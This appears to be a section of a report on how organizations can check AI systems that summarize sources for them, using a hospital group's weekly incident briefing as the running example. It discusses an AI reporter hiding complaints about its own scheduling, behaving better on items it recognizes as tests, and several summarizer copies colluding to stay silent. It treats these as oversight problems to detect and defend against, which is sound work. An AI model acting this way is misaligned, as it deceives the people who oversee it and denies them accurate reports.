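With 50 draws, even a yellow urn produces at least one A 99.5% of the time, so an A hand-picked from 50 balls is almost no evidence of which urn it came from. Readers partly understood this. Shown a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% when it was the only ball drawn and at 64% when the sender had picked it from 50. If all senders had shown their best ball, the right answer in the second case would have been about 50%. Not all of them did, but even given what senders actually did, readers made only about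 two-thirds to four-fifths of the necessary correction for the larger pools, although they knew exactly how large the pool was. The counts in a flow diagram should therefore make a principal more skeptical, but probably not skeptical enough.

Some senders held back flattering balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they did not want to mislead. In the two sets of sessions that Farina and colleagues describe in most detail, these senders made up 9% and 17% of all senders, and they earned less than those who always showed their best evidence. Training that rewarded an AI system for its readers' favorable reactions would probably discourage the same restraint.

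Longer reports do not reliably solve the problem. Letting senders show three balls instead of one raised the correlation between the reader's guess and the truth from 0.26 to 0.62 when the pool held ten balls, but made no significant difference when it held 50. Farina and colleagues suggest that the reader could instead require particular pieces of information, but they warn that this can stop senders from choosing something more informative.

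For a briefing, that could mean a fixed line each week for the number of scheduling complaints and the most serious one. This restores the conditions for unraveling, because there is room for the figure and the principal knows that the reporter has it. The principal should then assume the worst if the line is blank.

It is doubtful that readers would interpret it that way. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) gave senders two numbers, so readers could often see one and notice that the other was missing. Readers grew no more skeptical of the missing number, but senders expected them to, and disclosed 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5% when they had only one number. A fixed line might therefore influence a reporter that anticipates skepticism, even if the reader is not especially alert. But a reporter that drops rare items while compressing does not anticipate the reader's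 reaction, so the principal needs a habit of checking, such as sending an assistant to the database whenever the line is blank.

### Testing whether the stated rule is the real one

European Union law already requires some companies to state their selection criteria. Under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, online platforms that use software to recommend content must state the software's main parameters in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A 2019 regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses introduced a similar duty for rankings in online marketplaces and search engines, but did not make companies reveal their algorithms. These duties would not normally cover an AI system that briefs the organization using it. They also require much less disclosure than a flow diagram does, since a platform can name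 its main criteria without saying how many items each one removed.

A named criterion can be accurate and still conceal a good deal. A reporter might truthfully state that it selects by severity while consistently rating software problems as less severe than the same problems caused by people. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms pay for yearly independent audits, which gives an outsider a chance to look behind the stated criteria. A hospital group can check its own reporter with a paired-item test, which works much like the job-application experiment:

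1. Take a real incident report from a past week, such as one about an operation that started four hours late because of a double booking.
2. Write two versions that differ in one feature. In one, the scheduling software made the double booking, and in the other the booking office did.
3. Put each version into its own copy of that week's source pool, so that the reporter never sees both together.
4. Have the reporter write a briefing from each copy, and record whether the briefing conveys the incident.
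5. Repeat this with many incidents and compare the inclusion rates.

Suppose that the group tests 200 pairs. The briefings include both versions of 60 pairs and neither version of 100. Of the other 40 pairs, they include only the booking-office version of 35 and only the software version of five. The inclusion rates are 47.5% for the booking office and 32.5% for the software. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the briefings would include only one version of some pairs even if the cause had no effect on what the model reported, but those differences should fall about equally in both directions. A split at least as uneven as 35 to five would occur by chance in about one in 700,000 tests with 40 such pairs.

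Incidents near the borderline are the most useful, because the briefing will include a death and omit a lost pen whichever version is used. The same method can check features that are supposed to affect inclusion. If the stated rule is to include every incident in which a patient needed extra treatment, adding extra treatment to a report should raise its inclusion rate to nearly 100%.

A difference in inclusion rates does not by itself prove bias. A software fault could recur in every hospital in the group, which might be a good reason to treat it differently from a clerk's mistake, but only by including it in the briefing more often. The test also covers only the features that somebody thought to vary. And a reporter that conceals strategically might recognize a planted item and behave better when handling it. Lane and Zhou faced a similar risk with employers, so they always sent the same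 version of a graduate's CV to the same organization, since two otherwise identical CVs with different degrees would have looked suspicious. Using real reports with a few words changed also helps avoid suspicion.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

The hospital's reporter selects reports about its own decisions. It could disclose this with a warning at the top of the briefing, such as "The system that wrote this also does the scheduling," but research on human advisors suggests that such warnings can make matters worse.

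Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisors who had better information. Estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisors earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and some of their estimators were told this. Advisors exaggerated more when their conflict was disclosed, and estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it, so disclosure increased advisors' earnings and reduced estimators' earnings. Cain and colleagues attribute the extra exaggeration partly to strategy, since an advisor who expects to be discounted can exaggerate to compensate, and partly to a feeling that it is acceptable to mislead a listener who has been warned. The effect on advisors has held up in later replication, but there is less evidence that disclosure changes how listeners use the advice.

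*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes another experiment, in which advisors gained if people chose the worse of two lotteries. Disclosing this interest raised the share of people who followed advice to choose the worse lottery from 52% to 81%, even though they reported trusting the advice less. People felt awkward about refusing, because a refusal would now imply that the advisor was corrupt. The effect was much weaker when the disclosure came from an outside source without the advisor's knowledge.

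Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, particularly when readers get repeated feedback or can punish biased advisors. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is deliberately lying. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy argue that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisors with reputations to protect compete for clients.

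How much of this carries over to AI is uncertain. A chief executive is unlikely to follow a briefing for fear of offending the software, so the social pressure should be weaker. There is no direct evidence that a warning label makes a language model select more selfishly, though a system trained on readers' reactions could learn to compensate for their skepticism. Readers would still discount too little, because that is a human weakness. A general warning also leaves the chief executive with nothing specific to do, whereas after reading "we omitted 25 scheduling reports" they would know what to ask for. Loewenstein and colleagues caution that disclosure should not replace efforts to remove the conflict itself. Removing it would be fairly easy here, because the hospital group could have a different system, or a person, summarize the 25 scheduling reports.

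## Letting the principal open the sources

A chief executive who learns that the briefing omitted 25 scheduling reports still needs a way to read them. Drill-down can let them do so if it covers every source available to the AI system. In most current products it covers only the sources the system cited, so it helps a principal catch errors in what the briefing says but is much less useful for finding omissions.

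### Forms of drill-down

The most familiar way to let a principal open the sources is to cite them for each claim. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes how ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM attach citations to individual statements and list the source documents in a side panel. The reader still has to open the document and decide whether it supports the statement, and the display doesn't show which statements most need checking.

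Quoted passages save some of that work. Researchers showed interviewees for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) a design in which clicking a citation opened a small panel with excerpts from the cited web page. *Traceable Text* (2024) linked individual phrases in a summary to the passages they summarize, and *PaperTrail* (2026) splits an answer into separate claims and sets matching evidence from the source papers beside them. Having software copy the quotation from the source is safer than having a language model retype it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic offers developers citations that point to exact characters in a document. These citations make such copying possible.

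A layered summary expands from a short version into longer ones. *Hierarchical Summarization for Longform Spoken Dialog* (2021) describes a system that first showed short summaries of the parts of a recording. Clicking a summary opened medium and long versions, the transcript and the audio, while a timeline showed which part of the recording each summary covered. A hospital group's incident reports could be layered in a similar way, with one page for the whole group, a page for each hospital and, underneath, a list of every report. But if an AI system writes the hospital pages, they are selective too, and only the list is sure to contain everything.

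Free search lets the principal look for anything in the source pool, whether or not the report mentions it. The tool could be a search box, a filter by category or a plain list of all 1,000 incident reports.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that every key claim should link to specific evidence, that the links should reveal contradictions between sources, and that checking should require little effort. Showing contradictory sources would reveal some omitted material, but the AI system would still have to find those sources and choose to show them.

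### From a line in the briefing to the incident report

Suppose this week's briefing says, "A patient on Ward 12 fell and broke a wrist while a call bell was out of order."

1. The chief executive moves the cursor over the citation and sees the number of the incident report and a sentence from it: "Bell not working, patient got up alone, fell, fractured left wrist."
2. The sentence supports the line in the briefing, so there is no commission error.
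3. The chief executive opens the full report and learns that the ward had asked for a repair nine days earlier.
4. Wondering whether other wards have the same problem, they search the incident database for "call bell". The search also finds a report about a night when every bell on Ward 3 failed. Nobody came to harm, and the briefing left it out, but the chief executive had been about to postpone replacing the bells.

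The report from Ward 3 is the only omission in the hospital example unrelated to scheduling. No citation led to it. The chief executive found it partly by luck, after following up on the briefing's mention of a bell.

### Vouching and tracing

Auditors distinguish two ways to check a report. In *vouching*, an auditor starts from an entry in a company's accounts and looks for the document behind it, such as an invoice. This catches false entries, such as a sale that never took place. In *tracing*, the auditor starts from a document and looks for the entry it should have produced. This catches missing entries, such as a bill the company never recorded. An auditor could vouch every debt in the accounts without discovering an unrecorded one, because there would be no entry to start from.

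Opening citations is a form of vouching, because it checks a briefing's claims against their sources. Suppose the hospital briefing cites all 50 reports it reflects, and the chief executive spends 50 minutes opening every one. All 50 support the briefing, but the chief executive still doesn't know about the six material reports it omitted.

Citations do not show everything that an AI system read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating them as a complete record of what a system retrieved, and points to research by Strauss and colleagues that distinguishes the web pages AI systems apparently visited from those they cited. For a complete record, a principal needs the log of which items reached the model.

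Tracing requires access to the source pool. The chief executive may find many of the 25 reports by searching for "scheduling", but they have to think of the subject first, and they will miss any report that uses other words, such as "operating room double-booked". Reading the complete list avoids both problems but takes far longer than the chief executive has.

The search should also bypass the AI system that does the reporting. If the chief executive asks the system whether anyone complained about scheduling, its answer depends on its own reading and selection, which are what the chief executive is trying to check. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, found this problem with news questions. Broadcasters told AI assistants to use the broadcaster's own coverage where possible, and the assistants sometimes wrongly replied that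 there was none. ChatGPT told the German broadcaster ZDF that ZDF had no coverage of the World Cup. When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about an alleged gesture by Elon Musk, it reported that, according to the site, Musk had not made the gesture.

Claims of absence are especially hard to check against sources. No single incident report can confirm a line such as "There were no serious incidents in the maternity wards", so the principal can test it only by searching the pool of reports or reading a complete list of them.

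### Whether citations support their claims

Even for catching false statements, citations help only if they lead to the right evidence. In the EBU study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers that the free versions of four assistants gave in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. These figures include answers without usable sources, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many references as "ceremonial citations", which made the answers look thoroughly researched but did not support the claims.

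Onweller and colleagues tested 14 newer models on research questions that required searching the web. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. These are some of their results:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
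| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will therefore usually see something that looks right. Newer models were not reliably better, since Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2.

More searching made the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on a model's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were relevant. Citations in a briefing that draws on 1,000 documents may also be unreliable, although the experiment used the open web and not an organization's own files.

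The true rates of support may be higher than these, because the language model that judged the citations counted uncertain cases as failures. The researchers' software also applied each citation to any uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so some failures may involve sentences the citation wasn't meant to cover. Other tests have produced better scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and a 2026 benchmark on which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Since these rates may not apply to a principal's own briefings, the principal would do better to have someone check a few dozen citations from past weeks.

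A correct answer can also have poor citations. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted under that title by the Miami Herald in 2026, reports the startup Oumi's tests of 4,326 Google searches. Between October and February, the accuracy of AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble what people search for. If the trend is real, AI Overviews make fewer mistakes, but readers have a harder time confirming that an answer is right.

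### How often readers open the sources

The Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, report that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on only about 1% of their visits to results pages with an Overview. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. The paper adds statistical controls but uses the same month of data as Pew's earlier findings, so it can't be used to judge whether habits have changed since. The true rate of clicks on cited sources may be somewhat above 1%, because Pew counted clicks on no more than three cited links per Overview and collected the Overviews in April, after the searches.

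People's own accounts are very different. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links. According to the trade publication Press Gazette, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said the same of chatbot answers. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) cautions that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds best. It also found that chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news, so those who click may be doing useful checking.

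Experiments have found rates of source checking in between these. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants put their own questions to a chatbot and checked the citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, just under 10%. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users interacted with references the most of any system's users, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%.

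How sources are displayed affects hovering more than clicking. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared four ways of showing sources and found that participants opened the full text less than once per round with each of them. Hovering was much more common, but it did not increase over the conversation when they had to expand a collapsed list to see the citations. Readers are therefore more likely to look at a quoted passage that appears on hovering than at a long document behind a link.

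Executives reading a briefing have more at stake than someone looking up a fact at home, so they might check the sources more often, but they usually have less time.

### What citations do to trust

Citations also increase the trust of readers who never open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a randomized experiment with 4,927 Americans, who saw AI-written search answers with or without references. The references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them by the same amount whether or not the references were valid.

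Ding and colleagues also found that citations raised trust even when they pointed to pages picked at random from other participants' questions. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did, perhaps because an unrelated web address is easy to notice. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants who checked citations reported less trust in the answers, but checking may not have lowered it, since people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check.

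The danger in selective reporting is that readers may take citations as a sign of completeness, which citations can't establish. Li and Aral's measure of trust included whether an answer seemed complete, but they combined this with four other questions, so the result doesn't show whether references affected how complete an answer seemed. Printing "cites 50 of 1,000 reports" next to the citations would remind the chief executive how many reports aren't cited, though probably not forcefully enough.

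### When few people look

Access to sources is useful even if few people open them. One person who finds a problem, whether an assistant, a board member or an outside auditor, can warn everyone who relies on the report. A reporter that can't predict which statements people will check also risks getting caught whenever it makes a false one, though how much this deters it depends on how often people check and what happens when they find a problem.

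This argument is much stronger for false statements than for omissions, because an omitted item has no citation to open. If people check citations carefully but never search the source pool, a reporter with something to hide can protect itself by leaving the item out. Omission becomes risky only when somebody might search the pool.

The people who filed the incident reports could check the briefing with little effort. If the hospital group lets staff read it, a nurse who reported a double-booked operating room can see within a minute or two whether the briefing mentions the problem. The broadcasters in the EBU study could recognize false claims that they had not covered a story, because they knew their own archives. But most staff who looked would find their report missing for good reason, and somebody would have to pick out the few complaints that mattered.

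All these checks need a complete archive that the AI system cannot alter. Incident reports should go straight from the wards into a database that the system can read but not edit. If it could delete a scheduling complaint or move it into another category, the chief executive could search for the complaint and find nothing. If the reports were numbered consecutively, a deletion would leave a visible gap. Researchers have begun experimenting with records that agents cannot edit. For reports based on web pages, the archive should keep a copy of each page as the AI system saw it, because the original may change or disappear.

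The archive also needs protection from other people, who can plant false material in it. Thomas Germain, a podcast host at the BBC, published a blog post claiming he had won a fictitious hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google ranked him first among tech journalists who eat hot dogs and cited his victory. A reader who opened the post would have found that it supported Google's answer. Checking a report against its source can confirm that the two match, but not that the source is true.

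Finally, someone has to use the archive. An assistant who reads the scheduling reports each week could also search the archive for other subjects, choosing them without relying on the briefing. The chief executive could then save their few minutes for a report that a decision depends on. For example, if two AI systems disagree and have narrowed their dispute to one source, the chief executive could read that source.

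## Several summarizers working independently

Searching an archive works best when the chief executive already suspects something. To find problems that nobody suspects, the hospital group can have several AI systems independently summarize the week's 1,000 incident reports, then compare the briefings. If one briefing omits the scheduling complaints and another includes them, the chief executive knows to look at those complaints.

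The chief executive could receive every incident that at least one briefing includes, or a list of the differences between the briefings. They could also read one briefing as usual and get an alert when the others differ from it. Each of these methods works only if the systems omit different things.

### How fast omissions should disappear

Suppose that each summarizer misses a material item with probability m and that the misses are independent. All k summarizers then miss it with probability m^k, which shrinks quickly as k grows. A *shared blind spot*, a kind of item that several summarizers all tend to omit for the same reason, stops this from happening. If the blind spot covers a fraction b of the material items, and each summarizer independently misses the rest at a rate q, the probability that all of them miss an item is

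b + (1 − b)q^k

The original hospital briefing omitted six of 20 material reports, so m is 0.3. Five of the six were about the AI system's own scheduling. If every summarizer has that blind spot, b is 0.25 and q is 1/15.

| Summarizers | Items all of them miss, if misses are independent | Items all of them miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
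| 5 | 0.05 | 5.0 |

Testing a single summarizer could not distinguish these cases, because the summarizer misses six items on average in both. Comparing two summarizers could even mislead the chief executive, because their briefings agree more when they share the blind spot, even though more items are then missing from both. The two briefings differ on an average of 8.4 of the 20 material items when misses are independent (20 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7), but on only 1.9 with the shared blind spot.

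### Errors that models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Sharing a developer added about two percentage points, and an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than five. A principal who picks the most accurate models will therefore tend to pick ones that make the same mistakes.

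Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, which resembles summarizing in that a model selects a few items from a pool. Each firm had a randomly chosen language model rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if 20 firms had ranked them independently at random. Some of this overlap is harmless, because models that can recognize unsuitable applicants should all reject them.

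Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel of AI judges is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The calculation treats each judge's error as a random quantity with variance σ² and uses ρ for the average correlation between two judges' errors. The average of k such errors has variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, while the average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. Setting these equal gives the effective number of judges:

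n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Kohli measured the correlation between judges, ρ, at 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/ρ, about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if they had been independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. For human annotators, the equivalent number of independent judges was 5.79.

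The effective number measures how noisy an average is, not how many items every summarizer misses. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three summarizers each miss ten of 20 material items, and any two of them have five misses in common. All three may have missed the same five items, which are then absent from the combined summaries. Or each pair may have missed a different five, in which case every item appears in at least one summary. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

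Chen models joint failure with the blind-spot formula above. In Chen's tests, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly when the questions were multiple-choice, but every model got ten of them wrong when the models had to write their own answers. Writing a briefing is also open-ended, so multiple-choice tests may make models look more independent than they would be as summarizers.

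### Items that models omit together

Those studies, apart from the hiring simulation, concern wrong answers and judgments, so models could still differ in what they leave out of a summary. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this directly by having 13 models, none newer than 2024, summarize documents such as medical abstracts in 10 to 200 words, then checking which claims from each document remained. The models largely kept the same claims. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more with each other than with other models.

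The models' choices correlated only weakly with experts' priorities (0.24 on average). For example, three physicians all gave a clinical trial's statistical results the highest importance rating, but the models mostly omitted statistical significance from summaries shorter than 100 words. Combining short summaries from several of these models would probably not have restored it.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found a similar pattern in critiques of cancer research. The models tended to point out the same limitations in a paper, while human experts pointed out different and complementary ones.

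The most detailed evidence about why models omit the same items comes from finance. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four models search 15,600 American companies' annual reports for covenant thresholds, the numerical limits that a loan agreement sets for the borrower, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Two other models then read a sample of the reports in full. Gun estimated that all four models missed the threshold in about one in eight of the reports that stated one. About 5% of the reports in which all four found nothing did state a threshold, or about 1% under a narrower definition.

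Gun traced all 16 shared misses in the main sample to rules the four systems had in common. In five cases, the software that picked passages for the models to read left out the relevant clause. In eight, the instructions did not cover that kind of clause, and in two, a rule discarded thresholds stated as formulas. In the last case, all four models found the clause, but it ran across a page break, and the software rejected their quotations because they did not match the text exactly.

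Gun also changed one shared rule to see whether disagreement between the systems would reveal its effect. When the rule also counted the systems' findings from loan agreements attached to the reports, the share of reports that each system flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two systems rose by at most 0.3 points. A principal who relied on an alert for disagreements would hardly have noticed that the old rule was leaving out thresholds, because the alert only compares the systems with one another and can't detect an error they all make.

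Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, provide figures for selecting from a pool. People and AI systems read the titles and abstracts of 1,131 research papers to decide which should be read in full. Of these, 316 turned out to belong in the review. The column for independent misses below shows the product of the two individual miss rates.

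| Pair | Missed by each | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Papers passed on by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 55 and 54 | 40 | 9 | 548 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 55 and 72 | 21 | 13 | 820 |
| A lead reviewer and a team of assistants | 54 and 56 | 6 | 10 | 647 |

Running GPT-5.4 a second time recovered only 15 of the 55 papers it had missed. Fitting the blind-spot formula to its two runs gives a b of about 12%, which implies that even many more runs would leave about 39 of the 316 papers unfound. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because real papers do not divide neatly into those a model always misses and those it misses at random. Adding Gemini 3 worked better than running GPT-5.4 again, even though Gemini 3 was less accurate by itself. However, the pair passed along nearly three-quarters of all the papers.

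The human pair did best, but the comparison may overstate how well it did. Figalová and colleagues could confirm that a paper belonged in the review only if at least one of four screening procedures had passed it on, so these counts leave out papers that all four missed. Other research also suggests that people's misses are close to independent. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a trial in which single screeners missed 13% of relevant studies on average and pairs missed 3%. Pairs would have missed about 2% if their misses had been independent.

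### Making summarizers more independent

Using models from different developers is the obvious first step and seems to help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. But this combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so the improvement may have come from using a more capable reviewer.

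Summarizers from different developers, or even with very different designs, can still make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave 15 models rough estimation problems and found correlations of about 0.65 between different models' errors. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than across families. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, which only assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent.

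Choosing models by how they were made may be better than choosing them by who sells them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates how differently models were produced to predict whether they fail alike. *Hidden Clones* (2026) shows that when models in a family share most of their errors, a large group of them can be worth only about one vote. A principal comparing briefings from such models should not treat their agreement as several separate confirmations.

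Gun's results suggest that how the principal sets up the summarizers may matter as much as which models it chooses. The hospital group should let each summarizer read the incident database directly, because if one search tool chooses the reports for all of them, they will all miss whatever it misses. The group should also give them different instructions. One could look for the most serious harm while another looks for any problem involving software. The group could even tell them to argue opposite sides.

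Giving the summarizers different instructions helps only with blind spots that somebody already suspects, and asking the models about their priorities is a poor way to discover others. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* found an average correlation of only 0.33 between how important models rated a topic and how fully their summaries covered it.

Summarizers can also omit the same information because they share an incentive to do so. If they all run on the model that does the scheduling, each may have a reason to play down complaints about the scheduling. They could collude without communicating, because each copy could predict what the others would omit. Summarizers that share a memory or can leave notes in the database could coordinate more easily. The hospital group can prevent some of this by using at least one model that has no part in the scheduling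 and by keeping the summarizers' files separate.

Keeping summarizers separate matters even without any intent to collude. Song describes an earlier pilot in which later reviewers could see previous reviewers' conclusions and merely confirmed them.

The group could also discourage collusion by continuing to use whichever summarizers most often find material items that the others left out. A system would then improve its chances of being kept by breaking an agreement to stay silent. But a person would have to decide which of those items were material, because otherwise the systems could keep their places by filling their briefings with trivia.

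### The system that merges the briefings

Three briefings that each draw on 50 incident reports could cover as many as 150 reports, too many for one page. If another AI system shortens the combined briefing, it applies its own selection rule and can remove an item that one of the summarizers had found.

Published instructions for merging summaries show how an item that only one summarizer included could be lost. *Multi2* (2025) includes a prompt for combining several summaries into one that is clear, accurate, concise and complete. The prompt supplies the summaries but not the original documents, so the model can't check why one summarizer included something the others left out. *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization using LLMs and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a system that weights each summarizer and, in one mode, instructs the merging model to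 keep the key information from those with high weights. That instruction doesn't protect a material item that only a low-weight summarizer included.

Merging by majority vote is especially bad for rare items. Suppose each of five summarizers has a 20% chance of including a certain incident. At least one of them will include it 67% of the time, but a majority will include it only 6% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar loss when 15 models answered legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

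The hospital group can avoid using a merging model by having each summarizer list the incident reports it used by number. Ordinary software can then show which reports appear in only one briefing. Somebody has to read these reports, most of which will be immaterial, but no other model can omit an important one without anyone noticing.

### When more experts leave the principal worse off

An extra summarizer can do harm even though the principal is free to ignore it. Thordal-Le Quement, in *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, shows that the possibility of a second opinion can make the first one less informative.

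In the simplest version of the model, the true situation is equally likely to be low (−1), middle (0) or high (1). Every expert knows the truth. Honest experts want the principal to estimate it accurately, but biased ones want the estimate to be as high as possible, and the principal can't tell which experts are biased. Suppose 90% of experts are honest.

1. If the principal will consult only one expert, honest experts tell the truth and biased experts always answer "high". The principal allows for this by estimating 0.75 after "high". That is still more than the 0 they would estimate after "middle", so a biased expert has no reason to answer "middle".
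2. If the principal can consult a second expert, they will do so after hearing "high". When the truth is low, the second expert will probably expose the lie. A biased expert then does better by answering "middle", which the principal would accept without asking anyone else.
3. The principal can therefore no longer trust "middle". In the equilibrium that Thordal-Le Quement compares with the single consultation, honest experts reveal only whether the situation is low or not.

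With these numbers, the principal's average squared error is 0.14 when they consult one expert and 0.17 when they can consult two, even if the second opinion is free. The principal would do better by promising to consult only one expert, but a biased expert has no reason to believe the promise if a second opinion would be useful.

Consulting the experts at the same time can help. Thordal-Le Quement describes a 2010 model by Li in which experts consulted this way report just as they would alone, so the second can only add information. But in a 2013 model by Kawamura, experts exaggerate more as their number grows, because each has less influence on the result.

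These models apply only to reporters that anticipate how the principal will check them. To guard against such reporters, the hospital group can fix the number of summarizers in advance and run them all every week, instead of asking for a second briefing only when the first looks suspicious.

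## Presenting opposing cases side by side

Neutral summarizers can all omit the same thing, so the hospital group might instead give two AI systems opposite goals. Suppose the chief executive is deciding whether to let the scheduling software handle more of the hospitals' work. One system, the defender, argues for the expansion, and the other, the critic, argues against it. A critic that had read the five material scheduling reports missing from the weekly briefing would have reason to put them at the top of its page.

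### Why an opponent reveals what the other side hides

Unraveling fails if the principal is too trusting. Suppose that, in the earlier game with numbers from 1 to 5, the principal guesses the average, 3, whenever nobody shows a number. The reporter, who wants a high estimate, then hides every 1 and 2.

If an opponent also knows the number and wants a low estimate, the opponent shows every 1 and 2, and the reporter shows every 4 and 5. Neither gains by showing a 3, but the principal guesses 3 when shown nothing. The principal is right every time without thinking about anyone's motives, because any wrong guess gives one of the two a reason to correct it. If both wanted a high estimate, both would hide the 1s and 2s, and the principal would be no better off than with the reporter alone.

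*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows when competition between such parties is useful. A principal may not need it if they reason well about motives and know which facts to ask about and what each party wants. Without that skill or knowledge, they can't generally rely on competition to bring out everything relevant. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for either.

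That last case is promising for a chief executive who has only ten minutes. It requires a critic that can read every scheduling report and gains when the chief executive sees the bad ones. A second copy of the scheduling system, told to play the critic, would meet the first requirement but might not meet the second. The parties must also be unable to fake evidence, which is another reason to keep the incident reports in a database that neither system can edit.

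### Giving each side a reason to search

An opposing agent can't reveal a report it hasn't opened, and AI agents often skip files. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that two advocates may search harder than one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains the reasoning.

Suppose the chief executive can expand the software's role, cut it back or leave it alone. They can't see how hard an investigator looked, so they base the reward on the decision. Evidence on just one side leads to a change in that direction, while evidence on both sides, or none, leaves the role unchanged. An investigator who finds a strong argument for expansion and then an equally strong one against it gets the same reward as if they had found nothing, so it is hard to reward one person for finding both. With two advocates, the chief executive can reward one when the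 evidence leads to expansion and the other when it leads to a cutback, so each has a reason to search.

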